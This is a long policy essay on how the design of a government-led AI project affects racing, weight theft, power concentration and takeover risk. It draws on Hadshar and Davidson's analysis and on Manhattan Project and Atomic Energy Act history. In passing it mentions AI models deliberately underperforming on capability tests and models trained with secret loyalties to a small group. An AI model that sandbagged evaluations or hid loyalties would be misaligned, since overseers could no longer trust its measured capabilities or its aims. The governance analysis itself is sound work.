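# Design choices that decide whether a national AI project does good or harm

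## What a national AI project is and which choices define it

A national AI project is a programme in which one government directs the development of the most capable AI systems, whether or not it owns the companies that do the work. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" of this kind. Whether such a project would be better than leaving the work to several regulated private companies depends on how it is designed, because the term covers programmes that would have nearly opposite effects.

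Judging a national AI project requires knowing its design, because the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" could fairly describe very different projects. In one, the president buys up the country's supply of AI chips, moves the best researchers to a closed site and orders them to build superhuman AI before a rival state does. The only outside check is a committee that reads quarterly summaries. In another, Congress writes down what the project may train, a board of specialists has to vote before each larger step, private companies receive the finished models and compete to sell them, and allied governments hold shares and votes. The first project would give a few officials a technology that nobody else could check, and it would give the rival a reason to race, steal or attack. The second would reduce those dangers, but it would probably be slower and involve more people who could leak something.

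Such a programme usually aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines AGI as systems about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, and good enough to replace any remote worker. William MacAskill uses a stricter definition in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which proposes a joint project of mainly democratic states. His AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. His draft treaty is interim, and members must replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, with an expert committee ruling on the date of AGI if necessary. A looser definition of AGI could bring that renegotiation forward.

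Developers train these systems on many thousands of specialized chips, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the chips or the research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

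Frontier training means a run that aims to produce the most capable models yet. Officials can identify such a run by the number of elementary operations the chips perform. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. MacAskill's proposed treaty would set a limit of 10²⁷ and let the new international body change it as algorithms improve. Governments may be able to enforce such thresholds because frontier training still needs so much hardware, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

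By late 2026 the companies were asking for limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of a model, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades, though the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. The large laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but no law had followed.

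### From regulation to public ownership

Regulation is at the light end of the range of government control. Companies choose what to build, while the law requires them to test and report certain things and forbids others. Amodei's November list is regulation of this kind: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Authority to block a training run also counts as regulation, because it lets the government forbid a run but not order one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the list regulatory capture, since large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models cannot.

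Soft nationalization, a term in use since 2024, is a middle option in which the government controls AI companies through contracts, rules, security demands and shareholdings without taking them over. The term came with a forecast that Washington would find it too costly to seize a trillion-dollar industry outright, and would instead add controls one at a time as its worries grew, such as stationing an official in the laboratory, requiring security clearances for researchers, or taking a seat on the board.

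These levers give a government very different amounts of control, and shareholdings are the clearest example. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for two kinds. Golden shares would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake, but not initiate decisions. Publicly held shares without votes would pay citizens part of the profits without changing who controls the company. A majority stake, such as the United States took in General Motors in 2009, lets the government choose the management. Public debate often fails to distinguish these cases. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), treats the Trump administration's acquisition of stakes in private companies as hypocrisy from people who used to denounce socialism. His criticism is about ownership and doesn't address who directs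 the research.

In the most extreme form of a national AI project, the state owns the AI developers. Ackerman argues for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he believes oligarchs should not hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes any move toward government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution has eventually brought calls for central management or state ownership, always with the same appeals to safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth.

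Kim's own precedent does not fit neatly into any of these positions. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the government factories at Muscle Shoals, in the Tennessee Valley, and for a lease on the dam that was to power them. Congress turned him down and later founded the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The equivalent for AI would be a state that owned computing capacity and electricity supply while private developers still chose what to train.

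Ownership is therefore a poor test of whether a national project exists. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might create one without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials and services. Read literally, it would let the president compel companies to accept AI contracts and then claim so much of the computing supply that nobody outside the project could carry out a frontier training run, which would be close to a ban for the rest of the industry. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

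An AI project becomes national when the government decides what gets built. The government can take on that role by nationalizing companies, founding its own laboratory or forming a public-private partnership, which Barnett and Scher think might later turn into full state control. Centralization is a further step that reduces the number of separate frontier developers in a country or alliance to one. A government could instead favour one developer and let its competitors continue.

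### Six design variables

A design variable is a feature of the project that its founders can set or must take into account. In the table, a strong setting is one that somebody cannot easily escape, and it is not necessarily the better one.

| Variable | What it settles | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the project may do, and whether anyone else may train comparable models | An order to reach AGI first, with no list of permitted work and no rule for outsiders | A written list of permitted work, and a computing limit above which outsiders need approval |
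| Oversight | Who outside the management can see the work, and who can stop it | A committee that receives reports | A board whose approval is required by statute before each major step |
| Legal limits | Which rules bind the project and the officials who use its systems | Internal policies that the executive can rewrite | Statutes that courts enforce and only the legislature can change |
| Sharing obligations | Who else gets access to models, information, profits or votes | A promise to spread the benefits later | Fixed shares of profits and votes, and a duty to supply models |
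| Security | How well the project protects its weights and methods, and how much secrecy that takes | Each contractor's ordinary commercial protection | Encrypted weights split among several holders, with protection against state-level attack |
| International context | Which states are partners or rivals, how large the lead is and which agreements hold | A solitary project with an unmeasured lead and no agreements | Partners with a say, a measured lead and agreements that inspectors can verify |

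In setting a national project's scope, founders can decide separately what the project does and what everyone else may do. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a central project that does only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations restricts everyone else instead. He wants at least a short monopoly so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, but that monopoly would also remove the competitors with the skill and motive to expose malpractice.

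Legal limits and oversight both restrain the project, but they work differently. A law forbids certain acts in advance, whoever is in charge. Hadshar and Davidson's examples are restrictions on the project's right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. An oversight body judges cases as they come up, which suits questions no legislator could have foreseen, such as whether a particular model is safe to train further. Oversight bodies vary in their power to act on their judgements. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, can make the Department of Energy respond to its recommendations but not accept them, so it falls between the two settings in the table.

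A national AI project can share both profits and control, or profits alone. In MacAskill's Forethought proposal, member countries would get profits and votes, companies that bought equity would get only profits, and outside countries that followed the project's rules would get some of the profits and the chance to buy access to its models. Keeping the project secret for security can shut out legislators, journalists and independent scientists as well as spies.

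International context is the variable that founders control least. They can invite partners and offer agreements, but they cannot choose how a rival responds, and they may not know how far ahead they are. Barnett and Scher point out that a rival's developers, or the models themselves, might deliberately underperform on capability tests.

### The outcomes to judge by

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control against the will of the people they were built to serve. The deepest disagreement in this literature is over how much weight to give this risk. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result if developers soon build AI that substantially surpasses humanity. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. People who disagree this much about the risk could agree about every other effect of a project's design and still disagree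 about whether the design does more good than harm.

Power concentration means that a small group of people gains control over others that existing institutions can no longer check. In the mild case, fewer people have a say in how society changes. In the extreme case, a group with sole access to the best systems carries out a coup and keeps power permanently. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who would misuse them, such as terrorists who want help with a biological weapon. War between states could follow if a government believed that a rival's project was about to leave it defenceless and attacked the rival's data centres while it still could.

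The distribution of benefits is easier to overlook than the other outcomes because it is not a catastrophe. How much of the world gains from AGI would depend on who receives the profits and who may use the systems. Distribution can also affect the other outcomes. MacAskill wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, partly for fairness and partly so that they have less reason to steal the weights or carelessly build a competitor.

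A single design choice can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. For example, a ban on outside developers reduces the number of places from which model weights can leak, but also the number of organizations able to resist the one developer that remains.

### Better than what

"Net beneficial" always contains a comparison. The counterfactual is what would happen without the project, and the same project can look tolerable beside one counterfactual and reckless beside another. Ratings by Barnett and Scher make the point with unusual clarity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, and they rate several possible futures on four risks:

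| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Lock-in here means that harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent. The project does better than light-touch regulation on misuse, worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control. It does no better than the halt on any of these four risks.

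The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they apply to one design. They define their national project as a race by the American government to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. This definition almost implies high risks of war and lock-in. A project with foreign partners, a board whose decisions are binding and no aim of dominance would need separate ratings.

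What would happen without the project can also change while its design stays the same. MacAskill compares his proposed international project with an American government project, regulated private development and a global project under the United Nations, and tentatively prefers his own. But he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, which is work in progress in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). His draft treaty is no worse, but the alternative looks better to him because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe, and that AI's acceleration of its own development will be relatively muted.

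Something similar would happen in the United States if Congress enacted Amodei's proposals. A national project created at the end of 2026 would replace companies bound by a voluntary accord. If the law came first, those companies would already face independent audits and a government able to stop a training run, and supporters of centralizing them would have to show what a national project could achieve that those powers could not.

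A fair comparison must also assume the same government in both cases. Hadshar and Davidson observe, in their note for Forethought, that a good central project and good regulation of several companies probably go together, since both depend on the American government doing its job well. Anyone who compares a well-run project with botched regulation needs to explain why the same officials would succeed at one task and fail at the other. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a possible explanation, which is that a single project can adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that the least careful competitor will gain from its caution. Regulators of several companies would have to enforce their thresholds on whichever company was most tempted to ignore them.

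## One project or several, as analysed by Hadshar and Davidson

Some plans for governing AI assume that the western developers should merge. Hadshar and Davidson thought nobody had examined this idea closely enough. In what they called a rough research note, published for Forethought in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, they examine what would change if the number of western AGI projects fell to one.

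Davidson and Hadshar use "centralizing" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They use "western" to mean mostly American. They treat Google DeepMind as an American company because most of its data centres are in the United States, and they expect AGI soon enough that no developer outside the United States and China could plausibly build it. If strong developers did appear in other western countries, merging them would do more good, since no single government could regulate a race across borders, but also more harm, since the merger would concentrate power further.

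In a long forum discussion of the note, Davidson narrowed the definition of centralized development to cases where only one project does pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. A law that makes every company seek approval before a larger training run does not count. One commenter objected that development is effectively centralized if a body decides who may train which models, when and how. Davidson kept the distinction because he thinks the best versions of a world with several developers would include such laws. He worries about one organization having sole control of the technology, which the power to refuse permission does not create.

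### Racing between companies and with China

Companies that compete to reach AGI have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Merging them into one project would remove much of that pressure within the West, though teams inside the project could still race each other. A government could instead restrain several companies by law. Competition can also raise standards. A company may examine a rival's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one and can recognize it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much.

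The hope that competition will raise standards has weakened since Hadshar and Davidson wrote. In 2025, one critic in the discussion said that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many users, including the critic, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

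The effect on racing with China depends mainly on how far ahead the United States is. A country with a long lead has less need to hurry, so speeding up American development now could allow it to slow down later. Pooling the West's AI chips might lengthen the lead enough for a pause between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Davidson and Hadshar think this is the period when AI first threatens humanity's survival and when safety work is particularly valuable.

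Several things could cancel that gain. China might pool its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or try to obstruct the American project. The project itself would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop and wait, even with a long lead. And a lead makes a country less inclined to race only if its leaders know about the lead and respond to it rationally. Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate the size of any of these effects, and they conclude that a merger could either increase or decrease racing with China.

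Some readers thought that this passage underestimated how much a merger would slow development. One called the slowdown the most important consideration and cited nuclear fusion, where many groups had been learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the government money for a single type of large reactor. Another reader answered that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics, so centralization was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the Forethought note, argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, debugging and research priorities, which a lone project would probably make less well than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than to speed it up, but said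 she had not worked out how much more computing power the merged project would have.

Davidson conceded that the note had treated bureaucracy only as a threat to the American lead, when a slowdown would also give researchers more time to make AI safe. He did not favour slowing an organization by making it less competent, because that would also affect its safety work. A slower American project gains time for safety research if China is years behind, but if China is close, the delay may only give China the lead.

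### Theft, and the choice of what to hold equal

A single project would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on defence than any one company, and closer access to the government's security expertise. All else being equal, Davidson and Hadshar expect its model weights to be harder to steal. But a merger might lead China to mount more serious attacks sooner, before the defences were ready. The project might also be very large. In Hadshar's toy example, the government replaces three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000, so there is only one organization to protect but more than three times as many people who could leak something.

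Security at separate companies could also improve if the government provided it or required it by law, although compliance with very high standards might be hard to audit. One critic thought this far too hopeful, because a thief needs to succeed only once. In the critic's made-up example, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. With three companies to target, the thief spreads the effort more thinly and has only a 33 per cent chance against each, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the companies' models are about equally worth stealing.

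Hadshar told another reader with the same worry that security has to be good enough for the danger, which several projects might manage even if one project could do better. She expected the American government to be able to protect two to five projects at the fourth level, and perhaps the fifth, of a security scale whose top level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Her answer depends on every company getting this protection, since a thief would need to find only one company without it.

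Davidson and Hadshar think the better security from a merger is more likely to reduce proliferation to other actors than to keep the weights from China. Stronger defences stop weak thieves more reliably than strong ones, and China is among the strongest and would have more reason to try.

The most useful methodological objection in the discussion was that the note compares the two arrangements at the same date. By then a merged project with more computing power might have a more capable model than any of the separate companies would have had, and so attract more attempts at theft. But most of the risks depend on how capable the AI is, not on the date. The critic argued that at equal capability the weights are equally tempting to steal and the single project guards them better, so a merger reduces the chance of theft. If a merger also brings dangerous AI sooner, that is a drawback to weigh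 separately.

Hadshar accepted that her reasoning was probably somewhat confused. But she and Davidson still argued that China would try harder even at equal capability, because pooling US resources would show how much Washington thought was at stake. The critic found this plausible but said it described a motivation more than an incentive, and Hadshar and Davidson changed the word. The critic also said that a merger to make AI safe would send a different signal from one to beat China. Hadshar agreed, but thought the safety motive much less likely given how American politicians already talked about China.

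Comparing projects at equal capability is the cleaner method, and it makes the security case for a single project somewhat stronger than it is in the note. The signal a single project sends is still a real objection, and how strong it is depends on how the founders explain the project and which states they invite to join.

### Three routes to concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar describe three ways a single project would be more powerful than any one of several companies. It would have no western competitors to expose its misconduct, it would hold more resources, and it would lose a commercial reason to prove that its models serve the public rather than their developer.

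A single project would also give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly would face little of the competition that pushes companies to sell better products, sooner, to more people and at lower prices. One commenter was unconcerned, saying that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson replied that he worried about a massive imbalance of power between those with access and those without, which could have lasting effects even if the wait was short.

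Another commenter pointed out that a monopoly would have a strong reason to sell its models, since it could charge far more than they cost to run. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a monopoly can make that money on weaker models while keeping the best ones for itself and using them to extend its lead. The commenter accepted this but added that the monopoly would still be tempted to sell its best models too, even if it were more tempted to hoard them.

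The remaining route is closer integration with the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but its attention is limited and there is only one president, so officials would be more deeply involved if there were a single project. That project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and it and the government would be less able to act as a check on each other.

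All three routes would make a coup easier. The plotters might also train a model with secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. Davidson and Hadshar think this would probably be easier in a single project, where fewer outside experts could discover the loyalties. But they also note that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to move fast and skip the checks that would reveal such a bias. They also describe an unusual case in which a merger would spread power more widely. If separate American companies would have left China so far behind that the United States could dominate the world, a merger that slowed them down might leave the two countries more evenly matched. They give this case little weight because it requires so many things to be true.

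Founders can guard against all three routes with sharing obligations, published risk assessments and legal limits. Davidson and Hadshar consider these measures weaker than competition because they are matters of policy. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products. If a monopoly breaks a rule by no longer sharing its models, its overseers have to enforce that rule, and they may be unable to.

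### A tentative verdict against centralization

Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that it is unclear whether one project would be better than several. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and they have not seen a plan nearly robust enough to prevent abuse. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful. They see only modest benefits, since they expect regulation to handle racing between companies reasonably well and the government to make several developers secure if it wants to.

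The verdict depends on a guess that the analysis left open. Having said that the effect on racing with China could go either way, they assume in the verdict that this racing would probably intensify, and that centralizing would therefore do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Someone who accepted every step of the analysis but made the opposite guess about China could reach the opposite conclusion. The authors recognize this, and they list it among the ways in which they could be wrong:

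- Only a centralized project may be able to achieve good enough security.
- Regulation may fail to control racing between western companies, because good regulation is hard and the field is new.
- China may speed up less than the United States does, either because it lacks chips or because the American merger goes surprisingly well.
- Someone may design reliable ways for a single project to sell advanced AI and to prevent a coup.
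- AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, may be so likely or so bad that it outweighs the concentration of power.
- A very good single project may turn out to be politically achievable, or the achievable forms of regulation may be poor.
- Centralization may be inevitable, in which case only its form is open to choice.

Other writers weigh these considerations differently. *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the case for worry, comparing a single successful AGI project to Tolkien's ring, which was powerful enough to gain control of the rest of the world, though it allows that centralization might be the best option available. In a later proposal for Forethought, MacAskill expects most of the gains from an international project to come from a monopoly on AGI development and a structure that keeps the leading country from sliding into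 dictatorship. He also fears concentrated power, but thinks the right kind of monopoly could reduce that risk.

### How much depends on the risk of takeover

Several readers thought the conclusion followed from Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals. One argued that concentrated power is a danger only if the people who build the AI remain in control of it, and that if they are likely to lose control, the number of projects matters less than the quality of whichever project builds it first. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a higher estimate would not settle the question, because a merger that intensified the race with China could make AI takeover more likely. They also did not find it obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than rule by an AI, and they thought some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

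Another reader argued for fewer projects by comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are safe systems and some are misaligned. If destroying is easier than defending, one misaligned system can do more harm than a safe one can repair, so a careful civilization would draw as rarely as possible and use the time between draws to improve the urn's contents. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing.

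Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at building a safe system, and that she worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one that had to contend with powerful, well-behaved AIs. Davidson added that one good laboratory might save the rest by finding a reliable method for making AI safe, or by producing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads models to seek power, which would alarm developers and regulators everywhere. He would prefer five projects of which two had solved the problem to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that a company would share such valuable knowledge with its competitors. Davidson conceded that the argument could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world, and he expected his view to hold only at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years. Each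 of them relies on a guess about whether defence can keep up with attack, for which the discussion offers more intuition than evidence.

### An invented example

The design of a centralized project can determine whether it is safer than several regulated companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that with several regulated companies the chance of AI takeover is 10 per cent and the chance of dictatorship is 3 per cent. Centralizing reduces the chance of takeover to 8 per cent, but its effect on the chance of dictatorship depends on how well the project's checks work.

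| Invented case | AI takeover | Dictatorship | Total | Compared with several companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | 10% | 3% | 13% | |
| One project with weak checks | 8% | 8% | 16% | 3 points worse |
| One project with checks that work | 8% | 4% | 12% | 1 point better |

The merger lowers takeover risk by two points, so it is worthwhile as long as it raises dictatorship risk by less than two points. Both versions of the project have the same size, mission and effect on takeover risk, and the quality of the checks alone determines whether the increase in dictatorship risk stays below two points.

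Adding the percentages treats the two outcomes as equally bad. If takeover is considered three times as bad as dictatorship, the total is 33 for several companies and 32 for the project with weak checks, so even that project is slightly better. Adding also assumes that the two outcomes never occur together, but this matters less. If they were independent, the chance of at least one outcome would be about 12.7, 15.4 and 11.7 per cent, and the order would be the same.

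Two further assumptions matter more. The calculation ignores war and proliferation, and it assumes that centralizing reduces takeover risk. If the merger instead provoked China into racing harder and takeover risk rose to 11 per cent, the total risk from the project with working checks would be 15 per cent, higher than that from the regulated companies. A higher starting level would support the objection about takeover risk. If takeover risk began at 50 per cent and centralizing reduced it by the same proportion, to 40 per cent, the ten points saved would exceed the five added by weak checks.

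### A project that only trains and tests

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the good and bad versions of a single project differ more from each other than a single project differs from several. A single project could be anything from an unchecked monopoly to an accountable institution, and regulation of several companies could range from rules that waste their time and prevent nothing to rules that reliably prevent disasters. They cannot say whether one project or several would be better without knowing which version of each would result. It is easy to choose between the good and bad versions of each, so they prefer to work on improving both rather than on making centralization more likely.

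This is a matter of judgement, but it also fits what reformers can influence. One commenter observed that the president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to centralize and then leave the details to people below them, who have more time to listen to suggestions.

Davidson and Hadshar's narrow project would give a single developer as little power as possible by limiting it to pre-training, safety tests and sharing its models with private companies. A comment in the discussion describes how the work would be divided. The project would also do any later training its own work needed, such as turning a model into an agent for AI research or checking whether a training technique was safe. More than five companies would adapt the models to particular uses, build products, sell access and test the safety of each use. The law would forbid the project to do anything beyond its own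 tasks, and outsiders would monitor it closely.

Under this arrangement, only one organization could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western companies could not race each other to build larger models. Customers would still have several sellers to choose from. The project could not charge them monopoly prices, and it could not use its profits and best models to lobby politicians or influence public opinion.

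The comment admits that more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the project's power in this way. The design has two visible weak points. First, the project keeps its AI research agents, which may be its most valuable product because they could help it build the next model faster than outsiders could follow. Second, the companies receive models that are only close to the best, so someone has to decide how large the gap may be and verify it without relying on the project's own account.

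For several companies, Hadshar and Davidson suggest the reverse arrangement, in which the companies keep doing their own pre-training but each needs approval from a central body before it trains a significantly more capable model. Both designs put one institution in charge of how fast the frontier advances, but in the second design that institution does not own the models.

### Whether centralization is inevitable

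Davidson and Hadshar reject the claim that the field will shrink to a single developer anyway, and they answer three arguments for it. If the claim were true, comparing one project with several would be pointless. People who believe it usually conclude that it is better to start building a good version of the single project now, and Davidson and Hadshar agree that this would follow.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that rising training costs suggest fewer developers will be able to afford to compete, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still make a profit. Antitrust law also makes a monopoly less likely. The profit calculation assumes that two sellers together earn as much as one would, but competition usually lowers prices. A commenter noted that competition between similar models had already pushed prices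 close to the cost of running them, and sometimes below it.

National security might also lead the government to centralize development. Hadshar and Davidson expect heavy government involvement but point out that it can take other forms, such as defence contracts and public-private partnerships. One commenter was sure that the US government would take control of AGI development but doubted that it would merge the companies, because the incoming Trump administration believed that bureaucracy slows things down.

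Hadshar and Davidson are most worried by the argument that AI may begin to improve itself so quickly that the leading developer leaves everyone else behind. That developer would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Davidson's test is whether it controls more than 99 per cent of economic output and can keep that control indefinitely. A race between several companies could therefore end in an unplanned monopoly.

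To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar propose putting the leader under outside oversight and requiring it to sell two things. It would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that it could neither hoard its capabilities nor charge monopoly prices for them. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If its best model took the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations, competitors could buy one that took 10²⁶ and build on it. The leader could still improve as fast as it liked, but each advance would also give its competitors a better model to start from.

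Hadshar and Davidson believe that such duties, if governments implemented them well, could reduce the risk of a decisive advantage to very low levels, though the leader would remain hugely powerful. They do not show why a factor of ten is the right gap. If AI research agents became much more useful between one level and the next, a tenfold gap could let the leader pull away. Selling weights would also conflict with security, because every buyer would hold another copy that could be stolen. The duty would be safe only if buyers protected their weights nearly as well as the leader did.

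## The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act, 1942 to 1958

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian help. It is useful for judging design choices because it is the best-documented national technology project and because the same laboratories and factories operated under two very different systems of control. During the war the Army ran them on the president's authority, with almost no outside check. From January 1947 a civilian commission ran them under a detailed statute, and a committee of Congress had a legal right to know everything the commission did.

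### Command and money in wartime

The project had a narrow scope. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the government published in August 1945, describes a planning meeting in December 1941 where James Conant, one of the heads of wartime research, said that only the military value of atomic bombs justified an all-out effort. In 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took over. The official history, Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, gives two reasons for this. The need for security suggested one of the armed services, and the engineers knew how to build large plants. General Leslie Groves took command that September. He answered to a few senior officials, including the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush, and they answered to President Roosevelt.

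At first officials paid for the work with money that Congress had appropriated for other things. By 1944 they feared that Germany might be moving faster, and they wanted more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Stimson, Bush and others met privately with a few congressional leaders. They asked the leaders for $800 million, hidden under the heading "expediting production", and to discourage questions about it. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew the purpose. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item.

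Those few members could not check what the officials told them. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let his staff know where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, strongly impressed the House leaders at their briefing, which gave them a reason to trust the request.

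Officials told other members of Congress much less. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, described the problem of getting money from Congress while keeping the project secret. By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste had wanted to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, and the War Department had refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On This Day, FDR Approves Funding the Manhattan Project*.

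Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was harder to put off. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation if he learned nothing more. Patterson replied that he did not know what the project was himself, but that Bush and others with the highest qualifications backed it. Two friendlier congressmen suggested giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, apparently after Roosevelt's death.

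Congress could have refused to fund the Manhattan Project, and its leaders knowingly chose not to. But a legislature can control a secret project through its budget only if enough members know what the money is for and some of them can judge whether the project makes sense. In 1944 at most eight members knew, and they relied on the people asking for the money.

### The scientists' dissent

Some of the project's scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945 seven of them at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took it to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. A few days later the four scientists who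 advised Stimson's committee on atomic policy reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials had therefore considered a demonstration, but Franck's group had no chance to answer the advisers. It is uncertain whether all four advisers had read the report.

Leo Szilard had written the letter that Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt in 1939 to warn of atomic bombs. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels to Groves, who kept it until 1 August. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard later tried to publish the petition, the Army classified it.

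A separate channel might have changed nothing. Truman's senior advisers mostly favoured using the bomb, and the scientists disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 of them in Chicago that July, the largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new opportunity to surrender, an option that could be read in several ways. But the petition's fate depended on the officer whose programme it criticized rather than on its merits. Later designs for an AI project try to avoid this fault by giving dissenters a way to bypass management.

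### A civilian monopoly

After the war, the War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers run the new atomic agency. Many project scientists campaigned against it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they feared military control would signal to the world that the United States saw atomic energy as a weapon to guard rather than a technology to develop with others. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, and after long bargaining Truman signed a version of it in August 1946.

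The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, but could give private researchers only amounts too small for a weapon. Before it licensed any commercial use, it had to send Congress a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait 90 days while Congress was in session. It also had to refuse or restrict licences that would help create a private monopoly.

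The arrangement resembles Davidson and Hadshar's narrow AI project, but it was easier to apply to uranium. A laboratory could not turn a few grams into kilograms, and the commission could take the uranium back, whereas a company that had bought model weights could keep a copy.

Several bodies could influence the weapons work under the 1946 Act, but few could stop it:

| Body | What it could do | Could it stop weapons work? |
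|---|---|---|
| President | Consent to bomb production at least once a year, and fix the yearly output of fissionable material | Yes |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Own the plants and direct the work | Not against the president's orders |
| General Advisory Committee | Give scientific advice, as nine civilians meeting at least four times a year | No |
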